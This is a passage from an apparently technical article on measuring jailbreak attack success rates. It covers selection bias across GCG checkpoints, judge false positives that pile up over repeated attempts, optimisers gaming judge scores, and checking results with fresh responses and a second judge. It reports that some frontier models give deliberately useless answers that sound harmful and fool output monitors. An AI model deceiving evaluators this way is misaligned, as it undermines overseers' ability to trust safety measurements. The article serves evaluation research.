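| Checkpoints K | z_K | Expected top score, 100 test prompts | Expected top score, 400 test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 37% | 34% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 40% | 35% |
| 500 | 3.04 | 44% | 37% |

With 500 checkpoints and 100 test prompts, the team would report 44% for a text whose true ASR is 30%. The difference of 14 percentage points is entirely selection bias. If the team retested the winner on new prompts, the expected result would be 30%.

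The bias grows slowly with K, because z_K can't exceed √(2 ln K). The first 10 checkpoints add 7 percentage points of bias, and the next 490 add only 7 more. The bias also shrinks slowly as test prompts are added, because halving σ takes four times as many prompts. Getting the bias below one percentage point with 500 independent checkpoints would take about 19,000 test prompts, far more than any benchmark mentioned so far contains.

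### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens whenever people rank options by noisy estimates and take the top one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the decision maker should expect the chosen alternative to be worth less than its estimate.

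Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two inequalities. Let w be the checkpoint with the highest measured ASR and b the one with the highest true ASR. Then

measured(w) − true(w) ≥ measured(w) − true(b) ≥ measured(b) − true(b).

The left inequality holds because b's true ASR is at least as high as w's, and the right one holds because w has the highest measured ASR. Which checkpoint is truly best doesn't depend on the measurements, so the last difference is zero on average. The first difference, which is the selection bias, is therefore zero or more on average.

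The proof requires every checkpoint's score to be unbiased before the team chooses one. It doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equal checkpoints. If the team also optimised the attack on the same 100 prompts, the scores may be too high even before anyone compares them.

### Why 500 checkpoints can behave like nine

The 44% figure depends on the checkpoints' errors being independent, but in a single run they aren't, because all 500 checkpoints are scored on the same test prompts. If these prompts happen to be easier to break than usual, every checkpoint scores too high, but none gains an advantage over the others. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses the general case, in which K models are scored on the same observations and their errors depend on one another even though the observations are independent.

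If every pair of checkpoints has errors with correlation ρ, each error can be split into a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part is zero on average and has no influence on which checkpoint wins. The checkpoint's own part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), which gives

selection bias = σ · √(1 − ρ) · z_K.

With ρ = 0.5, the expected top score of the 500 checkpoints falls from 44% to 40%. About 39 independent checkpoints would have the same expected top score, so the effective K is about 39.

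The correlation can easily be higher than that, because test prompts differ widely in difficulty. Suppose that at every checkpoint the same 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed, 60 never do and the other 20 succeed half the time. The true ASR is again 30%, but only the results on those last 20 prompts vary by chance. The standard deviation between checkpoints drops from 4.6 to 2.2 percentage points, the expected top score is about 37%, and the effective K is 9.

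Neighbouring checkpoints, such as steps 317 and 318, also have nearly the same text, because GCG replaces one token per step. The search sometimes returns to a text it has already visited. Similar texts tend to suit the same requests, so if one fits these 100 prompts unusually well, the other probably does too. How much this lowers the effective K depends on how the team generates responses. With greedy decoding, identical texts should get identical scores, so a repeated text adds no new candidate. With random sampling, a repeated text gets new responses and so another chance of a lucky score.

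The effective K matters for the invented team from the beginning, which reported 36% for step 317 when most of its checkpoints scored between 20% and 30%. If all 500 checkpoints had a true ASR of 25%, the expected top score would be 38% if their errors were independent and 34% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The team should therefore have expected a top score of about 36% even if step 317 was no better than step 500.

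### When some checkpoints really are better

The bias from taking the maximum is close to its worst when the checkpoints are equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it will usually score highest without any luck. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three alternatives whose true values are Δ standard errors apart. The bias values they first printed were too small because of a mistake in their simulation, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

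| Distance Δ between true values | Selection bias, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, three checkpoints with true ASRs of 21%, 30% and 39% are roughly 2 standard errors apart. The expected bias is then about 1 point, compared with nearly 4 if all three ASRs were equal. The article originally gave the bias at this distance as 0.05 standard errors, a quarter of the correct value, so real differences between checkpoints reduce the bias less than its first readers would have thought.

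A run with 500 checkpoints won't have such tidy gaps. It is more realistic to let the true ASRs vary around their average with a standard deviation τ. If both the true values and the errors are roughly normal and independent, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the 500 measured ASRs have an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Since variances add, the variance of the true ASRs, τ², is about 36 − 21 = 15, so real differences account for 15/36, or 42%, of the measured variance. The expected top score is 30 + 3.04 × 6, or about 48%, and the best estimate of that checkpoint's true ASR is 30 + 0.42 × 18, or just under 38%. By this estimate, the selected checkpoint is nearly 8 points above average, but its measured score overstates its true ASR by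 more than 10 points.

Smith and Winkler propose essentially this remedy of pulling a high estimate back towards the average. They combine each estimate with prior expectations about the true values, and if those expectations are right, the curse disappears. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get those expectations. A team with 500 scores can partly answer this by estimating the spread from the scores themselves, as above. But the calculation assumes independent errors, and if shared test prompts make the chance variation between checkpoints smaller than 4.6 points, it pulls the highest score back too far.

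The best way to estimate the winner's true value also depends on how much the candidates differ, which the team doesn't know beforehand. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, compares several methods and finds that cross-fitting works best when the candidates are similar. Cross-fitting means choosing the winner on one part of the data, scoring it on another, and then repeating this with the parts swapped. When the candidates differ moderately, methods that repeatedly resample the same data often have smaller errors.

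## How selection collects the judge's mistakes

A judge that accepts only 1% of harmless responses would count as very good. Suppose a team uses one to score a per-prompt attack on 100 test prompts. The attack can truly break 20 of them, and every response to the other 80 is harmless. The team collects 50 responses per prompt and counts a prompt as broken if the judge accepts any of them.

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it calls a harmless response a success. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one of K harmless responses is

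1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

With f = 0.01 and K = 50 this is 0.395, so about 32 of the 80 unbreakable prompts count as broken. Adding the 20 real successes gives an ASR of 52%. The precision, meaning the share of judge-declared successes that are real, is 20 out of about 52, or 39%.

On single responses, the judge was exactly as accurate as expected, correctly classifying 3,960 of the 4,000 harmless responses to the 80 prompts. But its 40 mistakes fell on about 32 different prompts, and the any-of-K rule counts a prompt as a successful attack if the judge wrongly flags even one of its 50 responses.

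The next table varies the number of responses and the judge's quality, assuming that the attack succeeds on the 20 breakable prompts every time.

| Responses per prompt K | ASR, f = 1% | Precision, f = 1% | ASR, f = 0.1% | Precision, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 96% | 20% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 21% | 96% |
| 50 | 52% | 39% | 24% | 84% |
| 500 | 99% | 20% | 51% | 39% |

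A judge with a tenth of the error rate inflates the ASR by nearly the same amount if it scores ten times as many responses. For a GCG run with 500 checkpoints, a false positive rate of one in a thousand is enough to more than double the ASR.

The 39% refers to prompts, and the responses the team saves may be worse. Suppose 5% of the target model's responses to a prompt the attack can break are truly harmful, and the judge accepts all of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. Then even for such a prompt, the first response the judge accepts is a mistake about one time in six.

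A team that selects one universal checkpoint picks up far fewer mistakes, because all 100 verdicts must come from the same step. With f = 1%, a checkpoint has 0.8 false successes on average, and the highest count among the 500 checkpoints is four or five if the mistakes are independent. The selected checkpoint would have an ASR of about 25%, compared with 99% if success at any of the 500 steps counted.

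### Mistakes that repeat

The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Many judges run without randomness, so they give the same response the same verdict every time. A stalled attack may also get nearly the same response at every step, and 50 verdicts then give the judge far fewer than 50 independent chances to make a mistake.

Some requests are also harder to judge than others. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the responses to 8 of the 80 unbreakable prompts and none of the responses to the other 72. The average f is still 1%, but 50 responses per prompt now produce about 8 false successes instead of 32, for an ASR of 28%. The formula with a single f overestimates the inflation when mistakes cluster on a few prompts. But those mistakes are harder to remove, because the judge will often repeat them on new responses to the same prompts.

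For a universal attack, correlation between the judge's mistakes can make the inflation much worse. Suppose one checkpoint in a hundred causes the target model to answer every request in a style that the judge always mistakes for compliance. The average f is again 1%, but about 5 of the 500 checkpoints have an ASR of 100%, and the team will select one of them. The effect of correlation depends on whether the mistakes are concentrated on a prompt, where extra ones add nothing to the any-of-K ASR, or on a checkpoint, where they all count towards the same score.

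### When the judge's score steers the search

So far we have assumed that the attack ignores the judge, so mistakes accumulate only because the team judges many iterations. If the optimiser instead uses the judge's score to decide which texts to keep, it moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, including harmless responses that the judge misreads, and f rises during the run.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* calls these implicit and explicit judge hacking. Its example of the implicit kind is Best-of-N (BoN), an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with random surface changes. With that many independent attempts, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01% has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Its example of the explicit kind is GCG-REINFORCE, which optimises a judge's score. Nobody designed either attack to deceive a judge. The paper is a little inconsistent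 about PAIR, which it places among the attacks that work without judge feedback but also describes as refining its prompts with feedback from a judge.

The most careful measurements of this effect come from training chat models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then optimise the chat model for a high predicted score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how this optimisation affects the real quality of the responses. Because human labels would have cost too much, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The study treated this model's score, called the gold score, as the true quality, and used the model's preferences to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

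The team then optimised against the small models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n responses and kept the one with the highest small-model score. In reinforcement learning, they changed the chat model's weights to raise that score. Both times the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed

gold(d) = d · (a − b·d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

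where d measures how far the selection has moved from the chat model's ordinary responses, and a and b depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team settled on this formula with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain would be real, as with a winning checkpoint's lead over the average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the small model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

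The gold score also fell under best-of-n sampling, which uses no feedback. Looking at enough responses can therefore turn up strange ones that the judge overrates, even if nothing steers the search towards them. Steering the search finds such responses faster. In reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only from 2.3 to 3.2 as n goes from 500 to 60,000. For a given small-model score, though, reinforcement learning was no more harmful, and its gold score peaked higher.

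How far a judge's score can be trusted under selection also depends on how much data went into the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, and then selected among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They prove that the real gain can't exceed

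σ · √(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and D is the square of Gao's d. For best-of-n, D is about ln n − 1, so the number of responses worth selecting from grows roughly in line with M. Past that point, further selection has little left to gain and may do damage.

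In the experiments, the highest real gain closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. Neither team tested a jailbreak judge, and both used a model's score as the truth, so the formulas don't show how many checkpoints a particular harm judge can handle. But they make it doubtful that a somewhat better judge would solve the problem.

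Reports from automated testing describe the same behaviour less formally. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt under development so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of those keywords. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) reports training runs in which the attacker earned rewards without a confirmed policy violation. Judge errors are one possible cause, but an attacker can also earn rewards when the safety filter is unavailable.

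*GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker on a rubric that measures how close a response comes to a maximally harmful answer. Its developers added two filters against gaming. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for something like a translation, because the response then gives the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. The translation case is more a flaw in the rubric than a misreading, because the response does contain harmful material but the rubric didn't express what the developers wanted to count.

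### Human labels for flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, uses human labels to check how often attacks benefit from judge errors. Its team used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B. The paper describes five attacks (repeated sampling of the bare request, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, BoN and PAIR), although it gives the number as four in one place.

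A fine-tuned version of StrongReject scored every response from 0 to 1. People labelled only the responses that scored above 0.5, because labelling the rest would have used most of the budget on obvious refusals. The annotators rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, an answer could count as harmful even if it wouldn't work in practice. The team reviewed 90 of the paid annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

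The preprint gives the size of its dataset as 6,642 labels in the abstract and 6,442 in the list of contributions. The larger number is probably right, because the team labelled 2,370 responses itself and paid to have another 4,272 labelled. The percentages for harmful and harmless responses also appear to be swapped. The 1,437 harmful responses are given as 78% of the data and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 5,205 is 78% of 6,642, and the ratings are described as becoming rarer from 1 to 5.

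If so, people judged that about four in five of the responses StrongReject flagged were harmless. By contrast, Mu found that StrongReject agreed with human labels 89.5% of the time on a fixed set of responses. The 22% precision is an average over this mix of attacks and models, and would have been different for another mix.

The team then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of these responses. Half of the responses for each pair of model and attack were harmful. Most of the judges did little better than guessing. On the sampled bare requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Accuracy also varied widely between requests. Keeping only the 41 requests easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% (the figure in the main text; a caption gives 53%) to 70%. Some of that increase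 is selection bias, because the team used the same labels to rank the requests and to compute the 70%.

### What "near chance" means here

A judge whose accuracy is close to chance on flagged responses can still be accurate across all of an attack's responses. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are refusals and StrongReject flags the other 100. A second judge that classifies all the refusals but only half of the flagged responses correctly is 95% accurate overall. The audit labelled only flagged responses, which removed nearly all the easy cases and kept the harmless responses that one judge had already misclassified.

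Selecting by verdict always picks a flagged response, so the audit tests judges where their mistakes matter most for selection. However, a team that selects with another judge would have a somewhat different set of flagged responses.

Balancing the data changes what 50% accuracy means. In the full set of labels, calling every response harmless would be right 78% of the time, and calling every response harmful would be right 22% of the time. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful responses, either rule scores exactly 50%. This stops a rule that ignores the responses from scoring well, but a judge can also score 50% by accepting everything that StrongReject accepted. Accuracy near 50% could therefore come from judges that make the same mistakes as StrongReject, rather than from nearly random verdicts.

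The scores behind the verdicts suggest that the judges also have trouble ranking these responses. For JailJudge, another of the four, the team calculated the probability that a harmful response scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for plain GCG, so no other threshold would have made the judge reliable. The low value for GCG-REINFORCE is only weak evidence that the attack actively exploited the judge. There were only about 140 balanced responses per pair of model and attack, which would give each value a standard error of about 0.05, and these are the lowest and highest of five values.

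### Correcting the ASR for precision

The audit corrects each attack's ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the example with 100 test prompts, 52% × 39% gives the true 20%. In one of the audit's comparisons, BoN had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

The correction works only if precision is measured on responses that went through the same selection. With one response per prompt, the judge in the example has a precision of 96%. A team that measured precision this way and applied it to the any-of-50 result would report a corrected ASR of 50%.

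The reversal for BoN may also be somewhat unfair. The audit's precision is the chance that a single flagged response is real, but an any-of-K ASR counts prompts, and 10,000 attempts may yield many flagged responses to the same prompt. If each has an independent 22% chance of being real, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is real, and a 92% chance for ten. Mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests, so the actual chance probably rises more slowly. The audit also uses its labels to calculate the chance that at least one flagged response is real, and recommends collecting several per request instead of stopping at the first.

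Multiplying by precision also doesn't correct for real successes that the judge missed. The audit doesn't show how many there were, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongReject rejected.

### Flat harm along the optimisation path

In the audit, people's ratings stayed about level over the run, the judges' scores didn't rise consistently, and later responses were no easier to judge. These results don't clearly show that optimisation made attacks stronger or that it exploited the judge. Stronger attacks might be expected to produce more harmful responses at later steps, and exploiting the judge should raise its scores without any increase in harm.

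Because of the filter, the curve can stay flat even while the attack improves. Suppose StrongReject flags 4 of 100 responses at an early step, of which 1 is actually harmful, and 40 of 100 at a late step, of which 10 are. The share of flagged responses that are harmful is 25% at both steps, but the attack produces ten times as many harmful responses at the late step. The audit's team similarly explains that if attacks mainly reduce refusals, as Beyer and colleagues had found, filtering out the refusals hides most of the attacks' progress.

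The flat curve is therefore compatible with a real increase in the number of successes. It gives less support to the idea that a late checkpoint's accepted responses are more trustworthy than an early one's. There is still little direct evidence that attacks actively exploit jailbreak judges, but passive accumulation of the judge's mistakes requires only a non-zero false-positive rate and many attempts.

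### From true success to expected ASR

With one response per prompt, the effect of judge errors on the ASR fits into one line. Let α be the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the f from before. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The same formula applies to the any-of-50 example if both rates are calculated per prompt instead of per response. The TPR is then 1, the FPR is 0.395, and the result is 0.2 + 0.395 × 0.8, or 52%.

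A judge can be equally accurate on two target models and still make the comparison between them unfair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second model is less safe, although only the judge's errors differ.

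Researchers who know both rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In practice the corrected rate can be very unreliable. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples and found a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 22%. With these rates, a measured ASR of 30% corresponds to a true success rate of 12%. But the FPR is based on only 11 mistakes in 50 examples, and its real value could plausibly be between 13% and 35%, so an attack that never worked could produce the measured 30%. If a judge is close to chance, TPR and FPR are nearly equal, which makes the correction's denominator close to zero and the correction unusable.

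### Why validation error rates don't carry over

A bigger validation set would narrow that range, but it might still give the wrong FPR for the attack. The FPR is an average over harmless responses, which differ greatly in how easily they mislead a judge. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 responses by hand and found that false positives came from incomplete or unfaithful answers, never from direct refusals. On one newer model, judges put the ASR at nearly 40% when the true figure was 10%.

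Suppose a judge never accepts a refusal but accepts 40% of evasive answers. If the harmless responses in its validation set are 95% refusals and 5% evasive answers, its measured FPR is 2%. Against a model that nearly always answers attacks evasively, the same judge's FPR is close to 40%.

A judge can make mistakes that are specific to certain models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, where a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked one safe style of response as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Huang's team, which developed Generation Exploitation, noticed that its judge was accepting responses made up entirely of placeholder or end-of-text markers, and filtered them out. Attacks that append nonsense text may also produce more rambling, made-up answers, and therefore more false positives, than attacks in plain language.

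Selection breaks the link to the validation set even if the mix of responses stays the same. The FPR describes harmless responses that nobody has chosen for their verdict. Among harmless responses that a researcher selected because the judge accepted them, the judge is wrong every time. The useful quantity after selection is the precision, and it depends on the target model as well as the judge:

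precision = TPR · α / (TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)).

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 96% if the attack truly succeeds on 20% of prompts, but only 48% if it succeeds on 1%. The successes it reports are therefore least reliable for the best-defended models, where a single success attracts the most attention. These figures assume one response per prompt, and more attempts can lower precision further.

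The published accuracy may also be too high because the judge's developers selected for it. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt for rating code on 15 directories, where it matched the labels 80% of the time, but it matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set contains those 15, the judge got 12 of them right and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, notes that people had labelled only 15 of the directories and a model calibrated to human labels had labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may be due to errors in those labels.

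### Missed successes and answers that only sound harmful

Judges also label some harmful responses as safe. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their examples in different styles without changing the substance. New human labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases. The table gives each judge's error rates on the original examples and the share of harmful responses it missed after they were rewritten to read like stories.

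| Judge | Harmless accepted, original | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% |

Each percentage is based on 50 examples, so one response changes it by 2 points. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase is too large to attribute to one or two responses. Deliberate changes had a larger effect. When the team surrounded the responses with harmless text, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original examples, classified every harmful response as safe.

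With one response per prompt, the successes a judge misses lower the ASR and can offset some or all of the inflation from false positives. Repeated attempts remove this offset. If an attack produces five truly harmful responses to a prompt and the judge misses each independently with a probability of 36%, it misses all five only 0.6% of the time. An any-of-K rule counts a prompt as a success if the judge accepts any response, however many others it rejects, so false positives accumulate while false negatives mostly disappear.

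False negatives don't disappear if the judge misses the same kind of response every time. A universal checkpoint that makes the target model tell harmful stories may then get a low score, and the team will choose a weaker checkpoint whose responses the judge scores higher. The reported ASR could overstate the selected checkpoint's true success rate and still be lower than the true rate of the best of the 500.

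Some harmless answers look harmful enough to fool nearly any judge that sees only the text. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found that some frontier models respond to malicious requests with answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong or useless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor they tested. How often models do this varies unpredictably, even within one model family, so this behaviour alone could make a comparison of two closely related models misleading.

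Such mistakes are perfectly correlated. If a model gives a plausible but useless answer whenever an attack gets past its refusal, the judge will accept the answer at every checkpoint, and more responses will only repeat the error. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* might have made the same error, since they rated apparent compliance and didn't check whether the instructions would work. If the four target models ever answered this way, the paper's estimate that about a fifth of the flagged responses were harmful could be too high.

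Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected these answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the target model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Researchers who attack a model through a company's interface can't use these probes because they can't access the activations.

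## Checking the chosen iteration with fresh responses and a second judge

Correcting a selected score requires error rates that a team seldom knows well enough, so it is often simpler to test the chosen checkpoint again. The team freezes the checkpoint's text, the target model's settings, the judge and the judge's threshold, then generates m new responses and has the judge score them. The team excludes the response that led to the checkpoint's selection. The share of new responses that the judge accepts, averaged over the test prompts, estimates Pr[J(R′ₛ; P) = 1], the chance that the judge accepts one new response to the chosen text.

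For a universal attack, scoring fresh responses removes the part of the checkpoint's score that came from lucky responses. In the earlier example, each of the 500 checkpoints always succeeds on 20 prompts, never on 60, and half the time on the other 20. The highest score was about 37%, although every checkpoint had a true ASR of 30%. New responses to the winning text would average 30%. They wouldn't remove an advantage that a text has on these particular 100 prompts, because the prompts stay the same.

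The check takes little computation. With m = 10 and 100 test prompts, it requires 1,000 responses, compared with 50,000 for judging every step. In a per-prompt GCG run, ten responses take about a ninth of the computation of one optimisation step.

### At least three successes in ten

The mean rate is enough for an ASR, but a team may also want to say which requests the attack breaks. It then needs a rule for each prompt, for instance that the judge must accept at least 3 of 10 new responses. If the judge accepts each response independently with probability p, a text passes with probability

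Pr[at least 3 of 10] = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

For a text that succeeds 30% of the time and a judge that makes no mistakes, this probability is 1 − 0.028 − 0.121 − 0.233, or 62%. For a text that never works and a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, it is about 0.01%. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Chance that the judge accepts a response | At least 1 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | All 10 |
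|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | practically 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 35% |

The per-prompt attack in the earlier example had an ASR of 52%. It really worked on 20 prompts, and did so every time, while on about 32 others the judge wrongly accepted one of 50 harmless responses. If those mistakes are independent, the 3-of-10 rule removes practically all 32 and keeps the 20 real successes, so the ASR drops to about 20%, the correct value.

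One new response per prompt would also remove nearly all the false successes, and over many prompts it gives a fair estimate of the one-shot ASR. But it understates what a persistent attacker can do. A text that works 30% of the time fails a single retest 70% of the time, yet someone who can send it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise notes that, even when a request contains no attack, one refusal doesn't rule out a harmful response if the user keeps asking.

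Counting a prompt as broken if any of the new responses succeeds inflates the ASR again. With ten new responses per prompt, about 3 of the 32 false successes return and the ASR is 23%. With 50, about 12 or 13 return and the ASR is 33%.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) goes to the other extreme and counts a jailbreak only if the judge labels all k evaluations harmful. It argues that lucky draws can inflate a single-response ASR. But for a checkpoint fixed in advance, lucky and unlucky draws cancel out on average, and the inflation appears only when someone selects for success. Requiring ten harmful responses out of ten is a reasonable test of whether an attack is dependable, but it is far too strict for testing whether the model is vulnerable, because a text that works half the time would almost always fail.

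The 3-of-10 rule rejects a text with a true 5% success rate 99% of the time. A team that cares about rare failures needs more responses and a higher threshold. If it collects 100 responses and still requires only three successes, the 5% text passes 88% of the time, but so does a worthless text 8% of the time if the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successes. Publishing the mean rate next to the pass rate lets readers apply their own threshold.

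The team also has to accept a failed check, because trying the next-best checkpoint, and then the one after that, is selecting again. If fifty texts each work 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that at least one passes the check.

### When the new response repeats the old one

Under greedy decoding, ten new responses to the same text should all be identical, so they contain no more information than the first.

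Greedy decoding doesn't always repeat a response exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues used a setting that should be equivalent to greedy decoding and still saw outputs that differed by a few words, possibly because they had split the model across several graphics processors and used low-precision arithmetic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this noise as usually negligible for models run locally, and reports that it changes ASR by at most 1 to 3 percentage points for some models queried in other ways. Differences this small don't provide a fresh test. Raising the temperature would produce real variation, but the team would then be testing the attack against a different configuration of the target model.

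New responses also don't help if the text reliably produces answers that fool the judge, because regeneration only removes errors that happen by chance. Suppose the target model gives evasive answers to the chosen text, and the judge wrongly accepts 40% of them. The text then passes the 3-of-10 rule 83% of the time, even though it never worked. If the judge accepts every such answer, the text gets a perfect score every time.

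### Two judges and their shared mistakes

A second judge can catch the first judge's repeatable mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. In the example with 20 real and 32 false successes, the second judge would score all 52 accepted responses. If it also has a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will accept perhaps one false success in every three runs of the experiment. The ASR is then just over 20%.

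Now suppose that it repeats 30% of the first judge's mistakes. Between nine and ten false successes survive, and the ASR reads about 29%. Precision has improved from 39% to 68%, but nearly a third of the confirmed successes are still false. A repeat rate of 30% sounds like a lot for judges that are each wrong only once in a hundred harmless responses, yet it takes only a moderate correlation. If both judges have the false-positive rate f and their mistakes have correlation ρ, then

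repeat rate = f + ρ(1 − f),

so ρ = 0.29 is enough.

Both judges have to accept the same response. If the team runs each judge separately on all 50 responses and counts a prompt when each accepts at least one response, even fully independent judges produce 12 or 13 false successes.

The second judge will also reject some real successes. If it misses 12% of them, the ASR in the example falls from 29% to 27%. That is closer to the true 20%, but only because two errors happen to partly cancel. Larger panels miss more real successes when all the judges must agree. If three judges each recognise 90% of real successes and their misses are independent, all three recognise only 73% of them.

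How correlated are real judges? By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges carry as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. In smaller groups drawn from its judges the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrives at about 2.2 for a panel of nine and finds almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

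These correlations don't necessarily apply to jailbreaks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, for example, the judges compared pairs of answers, and mistakes on such comparisons are much more common than one in a hundred. Still, the 30% in the example looks plausible rather than pessimistic.

### Four experiments that seem to disagree

Chouldechova and colleagues found the mildest result, a modest drop in ASR when a separate scorer, rather than the judge, picked the best response.

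That is weak evidence that one judge can safely do both jobs. The scorer and the judge were closely related models, so they probably learned many of the same mistakes. The drop could be small because both were accurate or because both were wrong about the same responses, and without human labels the experiment can't distinguish the two. Even the small drop may not be due to false positives, because a scorer can pick a harmless response when a harmful one was available.

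In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the inner judge, which grades each response and gives the attacker feedback. They then scored every response with the HarmBench judge, which took no part in the attack. The share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed with the choice of inner judge. But when only the inner judge's top-ranked prompt counted, the ASR rose with that judge's capability.

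So the inner judge did little to improve the attacker's prompts and mattered only for choosing among them. The team concludes that the loop doesn't need an expensive judge, since the choice can wait until the end. But the any-of-25 figure is stable partly because it doesn't depend on the inner judge's choice. It counts a request as broken if the HarmBench judge marks any of the 25 attempts as a success, so that judge's false positives add up. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the HarmBench judge would count 22% of unbreakable requests as broken, whichever judge was inside the loop. The rise in the top-ranked ASR is also a little ambiguous, because more capable inner judges agreed more with the HarmBench judge, and some of that agreement could be on responses that both misjudged.

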